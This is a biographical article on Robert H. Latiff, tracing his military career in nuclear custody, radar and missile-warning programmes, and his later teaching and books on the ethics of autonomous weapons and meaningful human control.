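# Robert H. Latiff: from Air Force general to writer and teacher on the ethics of military technology

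## Education and military career, 1971 to 2006

Robert H. Latiff is an American physicist and materials scientist who served as an officer in the US Army from 1974 to 1980 and then in the US Air Force until 2006, when he retired as a major general. He has since written two books on war and technology and taught weapons ethics at the University of Notre Dame. Much of this work concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand a weapon's or system's action well enough to decide on it and answer for it. He took up both subjects after three decades in institutions that build and operate such systems, where he was first a custodian of nuclear warheads and later managed radar and missile-warning programmes.

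Most of those years went to acquisition, the military's work of developing, buying, testing and sustaining weapons and other systems.

### Notre Dame and the Army, 1971 to 1980

Latiff is the son of a shopkeeper in Appalachia. Freedman (2014), in *A General in a Classroom Takes On the Ethics of War*, a New York Times profile, reports that he could afford a private university only through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which pays students' fees in return for military service. Many of his aunts and uncles had served in the Second World War, and he told the University of Notre Dame's *Researching Ethical Warfare Technology* that he probably wanted to serve anyway. At Notre Dame he studied Catholic theology and existential philosophy alongside science.

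Latiff's official U.S. Air Force biography, *Major General Robert H. Latiff*, lists a bachelor's degree in physics in 1971, followed by a master's in 1973 and a doctorate in 1974, both in materials science. His Notre Dame profile gives the graduate field as metallurgical engineering. He earned the graduate degrees between becoming a second lieutenant on 21 May 1971 and entering active service in 1974.

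The Army trained him first as an infantry officer at Fort Benning in Georgia, and then for six months at its Nuclear Weapons School at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. In March 1975 he went to West Germany, where he led an infantry platoon for a year. He worked with nuclear weapons for the next two years, as operations officer of the 162nd Ordnance Company and as commander of the 99th Ordnance Detachment. He became a captain in June 1976.

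Units of this kind existed because of a legal compromise. In 1957 President Eisenhower offered nuclear weapons to the NATO allies, but Congress would not allow an outright gift. USArmyGermany's *59th Ordnance Brigade*, a history compiled from Army documents and veterans' letters, explains that the weapons could be stored in allied countries but remained American property. Allied soldiers therefore manned the rockets and guns while small American detachments kept the warheads. American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at about 8,000 in the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

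A June 1976 station list places the 99th at Flensburg, close to the Danish border, in a warhead support role. According to James Sisk, who commanded the same detachment from 1985 to 1987, the Americans had custody of the interior of the storage site, German units secured the outside, and a German logistics company provided the transport. The warheads were meant for German rocket and artillery units nearby. Some details will have changed in the decade between the two commanders (the 1976 list still marks neighbouring detachments for the Honest John, an older rocket), but in both periods the Americans had custody of the warheads, and a German battery could not fire a nuclear round until they had handed it over.

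In practice, the job meant following procedures. Sisk later served on a team that prepared the brigade's units for inspection by checking vehicle tie-downs, emergency destruction plans, maintenance, convoys and personnel records. Another veteran of the brigade recalled a helicopter that came down hard in a farmer's field with two warheads aboard. His men moved the warheads to a second helicopter, flew on, and handed them over only after the next officer had signed a receipt. A named officer was responsible for each warhead at every point. Meaningful human control requires something similar, although custody of a warhead is the easy case because a warhead in storage does nothing until people act.

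Latiff left Germany in June 1978 and taught engineering at the US Military Academy at West Point, as an assistant professor, until May 1980.

### Engineering and the Pentagon, 1980 to 1996

He transferred to the Air Force in 1980 and worked for three years at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, first as a research engineer and then as deputy program manager in the Manufacturing Technology Program, which looked for better ways to produce military equipment. After a program manager's course in 1983, he moved to Air Force headquarters as a program element monitor, a staff officer who follows one line of the defence budget and explains it to those who approve the funding. He became a major in March 1984.

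His budget lines at first covered the industrial base, the factories and suppliers that weapons production depends on. Later they included the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and the National Aerospace Plane, which was meant to take off from a runway and fly into orbit. Neither project delivered what its sponsors had first promised. From 1987 to 1990 Latiff was deputy director of technology applications in the office of the Secretary of the Air Force, and he was promoted to lieutenant colonel in July 1988. After that post, he spent a year at Harvard's Kennedy School as a National Security Fellow.

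In June 1991 Latiff began working on systems for Cheyenne Mountain, the underground complex in Colorado that housed the country's missile-warning and space-tracking centres. He was program manager for the Space Defense Operations Center, then deputy program director and director of test operations for an upgrade of the whole complex. He became a colonel in December 1993. After seven months in charge of communications and airspace management systems, he returned in October 1995 as director of the office responsible for the complex's systems. He left that office in November 1996, having spent nearly five years in total on equipment he would later command.

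A program manager turns a requirement set by others into equipment that works. The manager divides the money between design, production and testing, and decides which faults the contractor must fix before delivery and which ones users can tolerate temporarily. Senior officials hold the manager accountable for cost, schedule and performance. Other people decide whether the country should have the system and how to use it in war.

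After he retired, Latiff told Harshaw (2017), in the Bloomberg interview *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot*, that he had not heard anyone in either the military or the defence industry ask whether they should be doing some of their research. He told Freedman that most people in the military, himself included for many years, felt that if troops needed something, the system should supply it with the fewest impediments. The way the work was divided may explain this silence better than indifference does, because a manager judged on cost and schedule has little reason to raise a question that could stop the programme.

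### Joint STARS, 1996 to 1999

In late 1996 Latiff took over Joint STARS, an Army and Air Force programme that put a radar on E-8C aircraft to track ground vehicles over a wide area. The official biography dates the appointment to November, while Aviation Week's *United States Air Force* gives 6 December. He was responsible for all of the system's development, acquisition and sustainment.

The radar could detect and track ground movement more than 120 miles away, deep behind a hostile border. Computers on the aircraft processed the returns, and a data link sent them immediately to ground stations, so an Army intelligence unit could watch traffic it had no other way of seeing. The system separated moving objects from stationary ones before anyone looked at a screen, but it was harder to identify a moving object and tell whether it was hostile. *Joint STARS wins award* (Heitman, 1997), an Air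 Force press release from that September, quotes the head of the programme's test force on plans to explore automatic target recognition, in which software identifies the object. In the first year of Latiff's tenure, people therefore still did much of the work of identifying the vehicles that the system found and tracked.

The Defense Acquisition Board, the Pentagon's senior panel for such decisions, had approved the programme for full-rate production in August 1996, before Latiff arrived. Earlier that year, two test aircraft had flown 100 sorties in 102 days in support of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia. Latiff's job was to replace test aircraft with production ones. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, delivered the second production E-8C on 14 December. He flew in it to Germany on 22 December, and within days it was on a mission for the Bosnia force. He went home on Christmas Day with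 the test aircraft, leaving only production models on operations for the first time. His remarks as program director in *Production Joint STARS Aircraft Delivered in Germany* (Heitman, 1997) concern delivery dates and aerial refuelling.

In March 1997, NATO officials who were considering buying Joint STARS watched a demonstration of it. Heitman (1997) reports in *Joint STARS Shines for NATO Meeting* that Northrop Grumman leased 25 vehicles and sent them around Melbourne, Florida, as mock targets. A circling E-8C tracked them and relayed the picture to Army ground stations, while the visitors followed on large screens. A senior Pentagon official later wrote that the demonstration had created new European interest in the system. That same month, an E-8C sent radar images to a ship at sea for the first time.

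The interest did not last. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World*, a 1997 Pentagon review cut the planned fleet from 19 aircraft to 13 in the belief that European members of NATO would buy some. Late that year, NATO decided not to buy any. *Aerospace World* (1998) reported that by the end of January 1998, Defense Secretary William Cohen had told reporters that the Pentagon would have to go back and see what it could work out with Congress. These events fell within Latiff's tenure, but the Pentagon's leadership and allied governments made the decisions, and neither report connects them with him.

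### Cheyenne Mountain, 1999 to 2000

In June 1999 Latiff became commander of the Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center, the Colorado command post that assessed warnings of air, missile and space attack on North America. It served both the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation, and US Space Command. His formal duty to NORAD was "integrated tactical warning and attack assessment", which meant detecting launches and judging whether they amounted to an attack, and on whom.

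The warning chain had few steps. Satellites with infrared sensors detected the heat of a missile's engines, and coastal radars scanned for missiles launched from submarines. NORAD would then inform the president, who alone could order a nuclear response, according to *Countdown to Doomsday*, the National Park Service's account of the Minuteman missile force. People worked at each stage, but they relied on computers to interpret the signals. This had been the case since the 1960s, when the complex opened with a system that centralised and automated the evaluation of surveillance data, according to the archived encyclopedia article *Cheyenne Mountain Complex*.

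The Los Angeles Times (1996) described a crew at work there in January 1996, when Latiff was directing the programme office for the complex. The crew kept a catalogue of objects in orbit, down to a three-inch piece of metal that might pierce a space shuttle, and otherwise waited and practised. In one exercise they rehearsed for an Iraqi missile attack on Riyadh, and a box on the screen marked where the warhead could land. A Canadian officer said that if they made a mistake, they would cause World War III.

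In November 1979, according to the U.S. Space Force, a test of new warning software at Cheyenne Mountain simulated a world war and sent out hundreds of artificial launch messages. The simulated attack reached live warning displays, and the alarm ended only after officers checked the satellites and radars themselves and found nothing. The episode illustrates why it matters that people in the warning chain can check the sensor data behind their displays. Latiff had first-hand experience of testing such systems, having directed test operations for the mountain's upgrade in the 1990s.

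The unusual event during his own command was the change of year from 1999 to 2000. Much old software stored the year as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900, and nobody could be certain how warning systems would behave. Time's *U.S. Missile Specialists Start Worrying About Y2K and the Bomb* reported that NORAD was more worried about Russia's computers than its own. If Russian screens went blank, or showed an American launch that had not happened, Moscow might act on the error. To reduce that risk, a temporary joint centre was set up at Peterson Air Force Base, 12 miles from the mountain. Crews of three American and three Russian officers, with two translators, watched warning data from Cheyenne Mountain and could call Moscow on a dedicated line. Russia declined to supply its own electronic data, though its officers could pass on information by voice, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000).

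A few days before the new year, the Washington Times (1999) described a weakness in this arrangement. The Russian officers would see processed signals but never the raw data that came into the mountain. If their own system reported an attack and an American air base told them there was none, they would have to decide which to believe. This is a serious objection because officers who could not check the data themselves could only pass on someone else's assurance. The nuclear specialist Bruce Blair called the centre "just a Band-Aid" that drew attention away from deeper problems on the Russian side.

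On the night of the rollover to 2000, the space commands counted seven minor faults in about 440 mission systems, and none affected a mission, according to SpaceRef's *Commands smoothly transition to 2000*. Some space surveillance sites, for example, moved to the right day and time but displayed the year as 1999 until staff corrected it by hand. Latiff can take only part of the credit, because the figure covers far more than his own centre and most of the four years of preparation came before he took command.

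He received his first star, as a brigadier general, on 1 March 2000 and left the mountain that September. The Washington Times (2008) reports that in 2006 the centre tracked a volley of North Korean missiles and alerted senior officials, when the president might have had only minutes to decide on a response. The missiles fell far from American shores. Within weeks his former post, which had been a sought-after command, was downgraded to a directorate.

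### The Electronic Systems Center and the NRO, 2000 to 2006

Latiff returned to Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts as vice commander of the Electronic Systems Center, which had managed both Joint STARS and the Cheyenne Mountain upgrade. He helped oversee officers who held the kind of job he had once held. He was there on 11 September 2001, when one of his neighbours died on the first aircraft to hit the World Trade Center. He supported sending troops to Afghanistan.

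In June 2002 he moved to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US agency that designs, buys and operates the country's spy satellites. For the first seventeen months he was director of advanced systems and technology. He led scientists, engineers and futurists who did research for later generations of satellites and built demonstrations to test their ideas.

In November 2003, the month of his promotion to major general, he took on a broader job as deputy director for system engineering. He managed the agency's whole acquisition process and acted as its chief architect. In that role he worked with senior program managers to define how its satellites and other systems should fit together, and ensured that they could work with civil and commercial systems where appropriate. The government classifies much of the NRO's work, and the public record lists his duties but no satellites, budgets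 or results, so outsiders cannot judge how well he performed them.

Short accounts of Latiff's career tend to overstate how much of it he spent developing weapons. Notre Dame's profile says he worked on nuclear weapons research and development in the Air Force, but the dated list of his posts places his nuclear weapons service in the Army, where he kept warheads and did not design them. Freedman credits him with overseeing advanced weapons research for both the Air Force and the CIA. The official biography lists no CIA post, and Freedman probably meant the NRO, which draws staff from both. Latiff's senior posts mostly involved detection, tracking and warning. They give him a stronger basis for discussing whether people can trust what a machine reports than for discussing how an autonomous weapon would behave in combat, of which he had no direct experience.

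He was at the NRO when the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. He doubted the case for the war enough to consider retiring in protest, but his mentor, a four-star general, told him nobody would notice a mere brigadier's gesture. He stayed and reluctantly signed stop-loss orders, which kept soldiers in service beyond their agreed time. "I didn't act on my deeply held disgust," he told Freedman, adding that this still clawed at him.

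His unease about technology was milder. He said in the same profile that nothing he saw had struck him as terrible, though a few things worried him. The examples he gave Harshaw were synthetic biology, whose ultimate effects nobody could foresee, and work on electromagnetics that touched on humans and lethality. He gave all these accounts years after the events, when he was already teaching the subject, and they may be tidier than what he thought at the time. But he had studied moral questions formally before he left the service, when the CIA sent him to a two-week seminar in Aspen, Colorado, with twelve-hour days on moral thinkers from Plato to Martin Luther King Jr. He retired on 1 November 2006, according to an archived copy of his U.S. Air Force biography.

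## Consulting, advisory work and teaching from 2006

After leaving the Air Force, Latiff first worked for Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large contractor to American defence and intelligence agencies. Aviation Week's *People on the Move* lists him as chief engineering and technology officer of its space and geospatial intelligence business, a field close to his previous work at the NRO. He was still a vice president at SAIC in 2008, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Materials for a Twenty-first Century Military* (2008). By February 2010 he was directing a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia and running a consulting firm, RLATIFF Associates.

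### Contractor, consultant and research professor

Latiff's clients have included the US intelligence community, corporations and universities, and he has worked on subjects including data mining and advanced analytics, according to a biography printed with the journalist Patrick McCloskey's essay *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon*. *Robert Latiff*, a profile from about 2013 by Notre Dame's Reilly Center, says he sat on the boards of several high-technology companies but does not name them. He was still advising corporations, universities and the military in 2026, according to the University of Colorado's *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff*.

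Latiff has therefore earned money from the defence sector while criticising its habits. He has consulted on data mining and also taught it to students as an ethical problem. His biographies do not name the companies, so readers cannot check whether any of them stood to gain from a position he took. His self-criticism in *A General in a Classroom Takes On the Ethics of War* concerns the Iraq war and his years of believing that troops should get whatever they needed. He neither criticises nor defends his consulting there. The income is not evidence that he is wrong, and the work has kept him close to the technology. But he has mostly called for public debate and better review of research, which a defence consultant can do without losing many clients.

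Biographies give him different titles at George Mason, probably because he worked there twice. In 2010 he directed the Intelligence and Security Research Center, part of the engineering school. According to Latiff's *Intelligence and Security Research Center* (2010), former senior officials with security clearances found out what the agencies needed and turned it into research problems for academics. The centre then sought the work either alongside large contractors or directly from the government. In May 2010 its projects included fingerprint statistics for the FBI and document forensics for an unnamed intelligence agency. It was also discussing ground systems with the NRO, less than four years after Latiff had retired from his post there.

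Two biographies from about 2013 and 2014 do not mention George Mason. George Mason University's undated profile, *Robert Latiff*, describes him as both a research professor and director of intelligence programs, and says that he taught at Notre Dame before coming to George Mason. He was already directing the centre at the start of the year in which he proposed his Notre Dame course, so that order makes sense only if he left George Mason and returned. By 2019 his biographies no longer listed the directorship. The Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study's *Robert Latiff*, which covers his fellowship there in 2019 and 2020, describes a part-time research professorship.

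### Materials and the National Academies

As a civilian, Latiff first publicly criticized the Pentagon over metals and minerals. In 2007 the National Academies, whose expert committees advise the government, asked him to chair a study of the National Defense Stockpile, a reserve of raw materials the government created in 1939 as war approached. The government had sold $1.6 billion worth of the materials since 1992, and Congress wanted to know whether the country still needed the stockpile.

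Latiff (2010) explains in *Managing Materials for a 21st Century Military* how planners were supposed to decide which materials to stockpile. They began with a war scenario and estimated the weapons and equipment it would consume. A model converted those needs into demand on each sector of American industry and added civilian demand. It then multiplied each sector's total by the amount of each material the sector had historically used. If the result exceeded expected imports and domestic production, the shortfall became a candidate for the stockpile.

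The committee found that the list of materials did not adequately cover new military needs. Historical coefficients were unlikely to correct that, because a material used only in the newest weapons would barely show up in past production. The existing stockpile goals had not come from the model, and they had not changed when the war scenarios did. The committee concluded that the stockpile was ineffective and that the Defense Department appeared not to fully understand its own needs for specific materials. It recommended a broader system for managing supply, with tools that included recycling and substitution as well as holding an inventory.

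The department acted on some of this. In April 2009 it told Congress that it would suspend sales of thirteen commodities and watch thirty-nine more. Two years later, in *Testimony on Strategic and Critical Minerals Policy*, Latiff (2011) credited the department before a House committee with halting sales and revising its model, but said he could not see progress toward a systematic way to determine what it needed. He also warned against thinking only of the rare earths, a group of metals used in missile guidance and jet engines, which were then getting most of the attention. He argued that securing ore would achieve little if the country depended on foreign plants to process it.

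He testified as chairman of the National Materials and Manufacturing Board, the Academies' standing group on the subject. By 2014 he had given up the chair but remained a member, according to the National Research Council's *3D Printing in Space* (2014), another study he chaired. Its biography of him lists him as a past member of the Air Force Studies Board. SpacePolicyOnline's *NRC Finds Too Much Hype About In-Space 3-D Printing* calls him a former chair of that board, but the Academies' own account of their membership is more authoritative. He had also chaired their Committee on Defense Materials, Manufacturing and Infrastructure.

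### The Notre Dame course

Latiff told the University of Notre Dame how he turned to ethics. When he retired, he said, the country was still reeling from the September 2001 attacks, and some of the many weapons being developed had begun to worry him. He called the university's Reilly Center for Science, Technology and Values to describe his concerns, and its staff asked him to help build a course and then to teach parts of it. He left out the years between his retirement and that call, when he was working for SAIC and seeking intelligence contracts for George Mason. His worry may well have begun in 2006, but he did not act on it at Notre Dame until 2010.

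That year the centre's director, Gerald McKenny, offered him a base there (Reilly Center, 2014). In spring 2014 Latiff taught The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies for the third time, so the first class probably met in 2012. His co-teacher that spring was Charles Pence, a doctoral candidate in the history and philosophy of science. The class had about 35 undergraduates from military officer training, peace studies, philosophy and engineering. Notre Dame requires every undergraduate to take two philosophy courses, which gave the class a ready supply of students.

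The readings ran from Thucydides and Thomas Aquinas to current policy on drones, cyberwarfare and soldiers enhanced by drugs or prostheses. Latiff opened the 2014 course with Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on using the crossbow against Christians. He moved on to the firebombing of Dresden, the atomic bombs and Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. He said Agent Orange had been expedient because it helped to find the enemy, and contended that nobody had thought about the long-term consequences. He also asked the class whether a country should use the newer weapons just because it has them and, if it does, how it could stop others from doing the same.

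Students ended the course by writing, in groups, a policy for the ethical use of a next-generation weapon. The exercise suited a class that included future officers because it made students commit to rules that someone could follow. In 2015 the groups covered nuclear, non-lethal, cyber and biological weapons, surveillance, soldier enhancement and robots, according to the Reilly Center's *Student Presentations from The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies* (2015).

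Latiff thinks many students arrive assuming that the military needs such weapons, and become engaged once he raises the ethical problems. Nobody appears to have measured whether the course changes what its graduates do in the military or in industry. Gamez's *"Just Future Wars" Conference Recap* describes it as one of the only courses of its kind in the country when it began. The course has lasted, and Latiff says many other universities have since developed similar ones. In September 2025 the Reilly Center held a conference in his honour, with papers on drone warfare in Ukraine and on who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

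### The "Robo-Rubicon" article and the Pentagon's rule

Latiff took the subject to a much larger audience on 15 March 2013, when the Wall Street Journal published *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches the Robo-Rubicon*, an opinion article he wrote with McCloskey, a member of the Reilly Center's advisory board. The title refers to the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, making civil war inevitable. Latiff and McCloskey (2013) expected the United States to reach a similar point of no return when it let machines decide to kill.

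The Wall Street Journal article made a prediction and a moral claim. It predicted that robotic weapons would end up with "no more than a veneer of human control", for three reasons. First, robots were cheaper than soldiers. The article cited a finding that personnel took half the defence budget, and a projection that they would take all of it by 2039 if their costs kept growing at the same rate and the budget rose only with inflation. Many robotic units cost a tenth as much as a soldier in the field. Second, operators would struggle to keep in contact with remote weapons in a war against Iran, North Korea or China, and a weapon that lost contact could protect itself only if it were autonomous. Third, computers would process battlefield data too fast for people to follow.

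The budget argument is the weakest of these. No government would let pay and pensions use up the whole defence budget, and long before 2039 it could cut benefits or troop numbers instead of buying autonomous weapons. The argument about communications is much stronger, and Latiff knew the problem first-hand from Joint STARS, which depended on a data link to ground stations. If an enemy can cut the link, a military must choose between a weapon that stops working and one that carries on alone, even if it has promised to keep a person in charge.

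Latiff and McCloskey's moral argument was that handing the decision to a machine reduces people to things. They argued that even enemies count as persons in a civilised society, and that the Geneva Conventions depend on recognising this. *The Three Laws*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye, agreed and went further, contending that merely developing fully autonomous weapons was a war crime. Some readers disagreed. One said that people have tortured and massacred throughout history, and that drones do not panic and shoot at everything in sight.

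Another reader called Latiff a career program manager with no operational experience, and added that ground robots could barely follow a set route, let alone tell soldiers from civilians. The criticism of his experience is only partly fair, since Latiff had commanded a nuclear weapons detachment and a missile-warning centre, though he had never used weapons of this kind in combat. The remark about navigation reflects the technology of 2013. Telling soldiers from civilians is harder, but robots' inability to do it would not refute the article, because a military under pressure to save money and move quickly might field them anyway, which would be worse.

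The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has worked on programming robots to obey the laws of war, poses a more serious challenge. If such a machine killed fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, it would be hard to explain to those civilians why a person should have made the decision. In his later essay, McCloskey replies that this is irrelevant because a robot that follows rules still makes no moral choice. The disagreement is about whether the wrong lies in the resulting deaths or in the fact that no one decided on them.

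McCloskey then weakens his position by accepting automatic defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun, on the grounds that people have a right to defend themselves. He says the Phalanx would also fire on an approaching aircraft with a pilot aboard. But if a machine's decision to kill degrades the person killed, it degrades that pilot too. The exception suggests that circumstances matter, including how much time there is and what a person decided beforehand. That view is more defensible than the article's absolute one, but somebody has to decide which circumstances justify letting a machine kill.

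The Pentagon had already tried to draw a line in November 2012, four months before the article appeared, when it issued Directive 3000.09. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It allowed supervised automatic defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships, as long as they did not select people as targets. Senior officials had to approve most other weapons that would choose and attack targets with lethal force, once before development and again before use in the field. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment and the two rounds of approval.

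The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who knows how a weapon behaves could send it into an area to pick its own targets and still comply. Whether that is meaningful human control depends on how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will do, and the pressures that Latiff and McCloskey described all make this harder. Their modest remedy, according to the Reilly Center, was for military decision-makers, think tanks, politicians and the public to debate limits on both research and deployment.

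### The ethics study for the Pentagon

Latiff was already helping with the research side of that debate. In 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most speculative research, asked the National Academies how it should handle the ethical, legal and social problems that new technologies raise. Privacy controversies had damaged some of DARPA's earlier programmes. The study committee first met in August 2011 and released its report in December 2013. *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (Chameau, Ballhaus and Lin, 2014) lists Latiff as one of the committee's eighteen members. He had chaired the study on the stockpile but did not chair this one.

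The committee identified a gap that Latiff would have recognised from his years as a program manager. The Pentagon required lawyers to check that a weapon complied with the law of armed conflict, but only when the weapon was close to procurement. By then the department had usually spent years and a great deal of money on it. The committee wanted agencies to start asking questions during research, and supplied a long list. Some concerned other countries, such as whether adversaries would copy a technology or whether American restraint might encourage theirs. Another was whether an application would give too much responsibility to "nonhuman systems".

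The National Academies made five recommendations:

- Senior leaders should publicly commit themselves to dealing with these issues and make someone accountable for them.
- Agencies should screen research proposals, review the troubling ones, monitor projects as they develop, engage the public and periodically check that the process is not too burdensome.
- Agencies should train program managers to recognise ethical, legal and social problems.
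- They should build up outside expertise.
- Universities and other research institutions should help their own researchers with such problems.

The committee did not say which weapons the country should forgo. It thought the problems a technology would cause were very hard to foresee at the outset, so it wanted monitoring to continue after approval. It also admitted that secret projects draw on fewer outside perspectives, a limitation that would apply to much of the work Latiff had overseen at the NRO.

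The plan's main weakness is its reliance on goodwill. The National Research Council addressed its advice to "interested" agencies, meaning those that already wanted to deal with such concerns, and asked that the process leave a "light footprint". Project teams kept the primary responsibility. A program manager could halt the work in response to a review, but would still answer for its cost and schedule. The committee avoided heavier rules because it feared they would turn into checklists that people completed without thinking. Even so, training enables a manager to raise an objection but does not make it safer to do so.

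Latiff wrote the chapter "Ethical Issues in Defense Systems Acquisition" for the *Routledge Handbook of Military Ethics* (2015). By 2019 his work for the Academies had moved away from materials. He was a member of their Intelligence Community Studies Board and Committee on International Security and Arms Control, according to The Common Good's *Major General Dr. Robert Latiff*. He also spoke at The Common Good's forum that year on artificial intelligence and warfare.

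## Two books on technology and war, 2017 to 2022

Latiff turned the material of his Notre Dame course into a book, *Future War*, which he wrote in 2015 and 2016. Knopf published it in September 2017. In 192 pages, he describes the weapons he expects, considers what they will do to soldiers, and urges Americans to take more interest in the wars their country fights.

### Weapons and soldiers in *Future War*

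In the opening pages, which Knopf Doubleday reprinted to publicise the book, Latiff imagines an attack on the United States. Malware makes the turbines in several East Coast power plants spin so fast that they break apart. An aircraft full of explosives flies into a rocket about to launch a national security satellite, and commandos with no identifiable nationality attack American and allied interests abroad.

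The New York Review of Books (2018) lists other, more exotic weapons from the book, including missiles that can both fly and swim, trucks that fire a painful heat ray, radio pulses that burn out electronics over a wide area, engineered germs, and hypersonic gliders that conventional missiles could hardly shoot down. The book also describes enhanced soldiers who feel no pain, heal quickly and have a neural link to swarms of semi-autonomous robots. The Pentagon was already moving in this general direction. Its "Third Offset" strategy sought an advantage from robotics, autonomous systems and cyber techniques, as earlier strategies had from nuclear weapons and then precision-guided bombs.

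Walker Mills, a Marine Corps officer, wrote in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War* that Latiff had failed to cover hypersonic weapons. Other reviewers noted that the book mentions them, so Mills is right only if he meant that Latiff gave them too little space. Mills also thought they mattered more in the near term than biologically modified soldiers, and that view has held up better. Russia has since fired hypersonic missiles at Ukraine, while enhanced soldiers are still mostly a subject of research.

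Latiff calls technology seductive, even addictive, because people enjoy its benefits before they have thought about its consequences. Latiff (2022) later gave a military explanation in *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, an essay on his second book. He argues that the United States won wars with tanks, radar, nuclear weapons and precision bombs, and so came to assume that it could always invent whatever it needed to win. He adds that a large project acquires its own momentum, as when work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered, although it had begun out of fear of a German bomb. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the United States was still at war with Japan and had a new reason to finish.

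Latiff's main worry about soldiers is that killing will become impersonal. According to Thompson's review, *Future War*, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Latiff expects machines to replace people at the front. Soldiers who no longer fear death may act less ethically, while their leaders become readier to fight. Computers will also set a pace that people cannot keep up with. Latiff regards death by algorithm as the ultimate indignity for a soldier, extending the moral claim of his 2013 article to the troops on his own side.

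Fear may not make soldiers behave better, and Arkin's case for military robots assumes it makes them behave worse. Latiff's point is stronger when applied to leaders, who may hesitate to start a war if their own troops will die in it.

Latiff uses short fictional scenes to show the effects on individuals. One soldier has to take orders from a robot squad leader, and another injects a drug to forget disturbing moments of combat. Such a drug might spare the soldier years of distress, but someone who cannot remember a killing can hardly learn from it or answer for it. Latiff also asks whether enhanced soldiers could readjust to civilian life.

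The New York Review of Books complained that Latiff had little of substance to say about how to deal with such problems. His one answer, according to Thompson, is that the United States should keep to its own standards even if its adversaries use new weapons unethically, and so persuade them by example. Adversaries may not follow, but the moral part of his argument does not depend on whether they do.

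### The public and the military

The jacket of Latiff's *Future War* (2017) describes the relationship between the American military and the public as "broken". Since conscription ended in 1973, only volunteers have served, and most Americans sacrificed little during nearly two decades of war in the Middle East. Latiff expects remote weapons to widen the gap between the military and the public. In a talk on the book at Southern Methodist University, which Kolcak reported, he said that drones and similar weapons had disconnected the public from the casualties of war.

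Latiff thinks the public praises the military instead of learning about it. Americans tend to call all their troops heroes, and he quotes a student who said that many of those being applauded had risked their lives about as much as a shop clerk in a rough neighbourhood. The military even calls desk workers "warfighters". He says the public derided the military after Vietnam but now reveres it in a way that discourages questions. He objects that citizens who admire the armed forces without understanding them are unlikely to ask why a president is sending them somewhere.

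Latiff blames politicians, the media and the military for this ignorance, along with a long tradition of anti-intellectualism. Thompson thought the last two chapters "border on diatribe" because they pile up unconnected anecdotes to show that all three willfully neglected their duty to inform the public. The criticism is fair, since anecdotes about ignorance cannot show that anyone intended it. Mills was more sympathetic to the narrower claim that political leaders do not understand technology. He recalled the 2018 Senate hearing at which Mark Zuckerberg had to explain that Facebook makes money from advertisements.

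Latiff's main remedy is education, for politicians and journalists as well as the public. He also wants the government to invest in science teaching, as it did under President Eisenhower, and to control the defence budget more tightly. He argues that Congress should replace the broad authorisation for military force it passed in 2001, and that the armed forces should rely less on private contractors. The State Department would take over many missions, and a new reserve force would supply some of the staff. Publishers Weekly's review of *Future War* (2017) praised the book's focus on ethics.

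Mills objected that Latiff did not explain how to pay for any of his proposals, and that many of them were old. Criticism of the 2001 authorisation, for example, dates from the vote itself, when one member of Congress opposed it as a licence for open-ended war.

Mills also thought it odd to call for national service while describing increasingly complex wars, since America's professional sergeants are partly a product of the volunteer force. He overstated the international trend away from conscription, because Russia and Norway, two of the countries he named, have kept it. But he raised a real difficulty, because the conscription Latiff wants for its effect on voters might weaken an army that needs years to train its specialists.

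### From the conduct of war to the decision to fight

In just war thinking, *jus in bello* concerns how a war is fought, and includes the rules that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not use excessive force. *Jus ad bellum* concerns when going to war is justified, including whether the cause is just and whether peaceful means have failed. *Future War* was mostly about conduct, but an army can obey every rule of conduct in a war that its government should not have started.

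Latiff had not planned a sequel, but according to the University of Notre Dame, he found that the first book had raised many questions it did not answer, particularly about when war is justified. He also thought the danger had grown because the administration in Washington was more belligerent and interest in AI had surged. He wrote *Future Peace* between 2018 and 2020, and the University of Notre Dame Press published it on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. It won a bronze medal for science and technology in that year's Foreword INDIES, an award for books from independent and university presses.

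Latiff does not oppose all war. *Robert H. Latiff*, a 2026 review by Khan, quotes a passage in which Latiff describes his aim as preventing unnecessary wars and ending the others quickly and humanely. He writes less about the tests for a just war than about the pressures that lead governments to skip them.

### How *Future Peace* connects technology to war

Latiff begins with weapons that are too complex for the people who use them. Many depend on thousands or millions of lines of code, and some use AI whose results even its designers cannot trace. He cites a 2018 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the study, testers took control of American weapon systems, largely undetected.

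People then hand more of their decisions to these machines. Latiff borrows the phrase "a giant armed nervous system" for a military whose sensors, computers and weapons are all connected. A commander who must act at once may do so without understanding the situation, and a president may have no time for diplomacy. Latiff contrasts this with Hal Moore, an American officer who would step back during a 1965 battle in Vietnam to consider what was happening and what was not.

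Rivalry makes mistakes more dangerous. While the United States spent more than a decade pursuing terrorists, China and Russia modernised their forces so that the Americans could not dominate them as they had Iraq. Continual deployments exhausted American troops, and Latiff argues that tired people make more errors, some of them deadly. The public pays too little attention to restrain the politicians who deploy the troops. He calls the result an "unstable equilibrium", in which one unexpected event could start a conflict.

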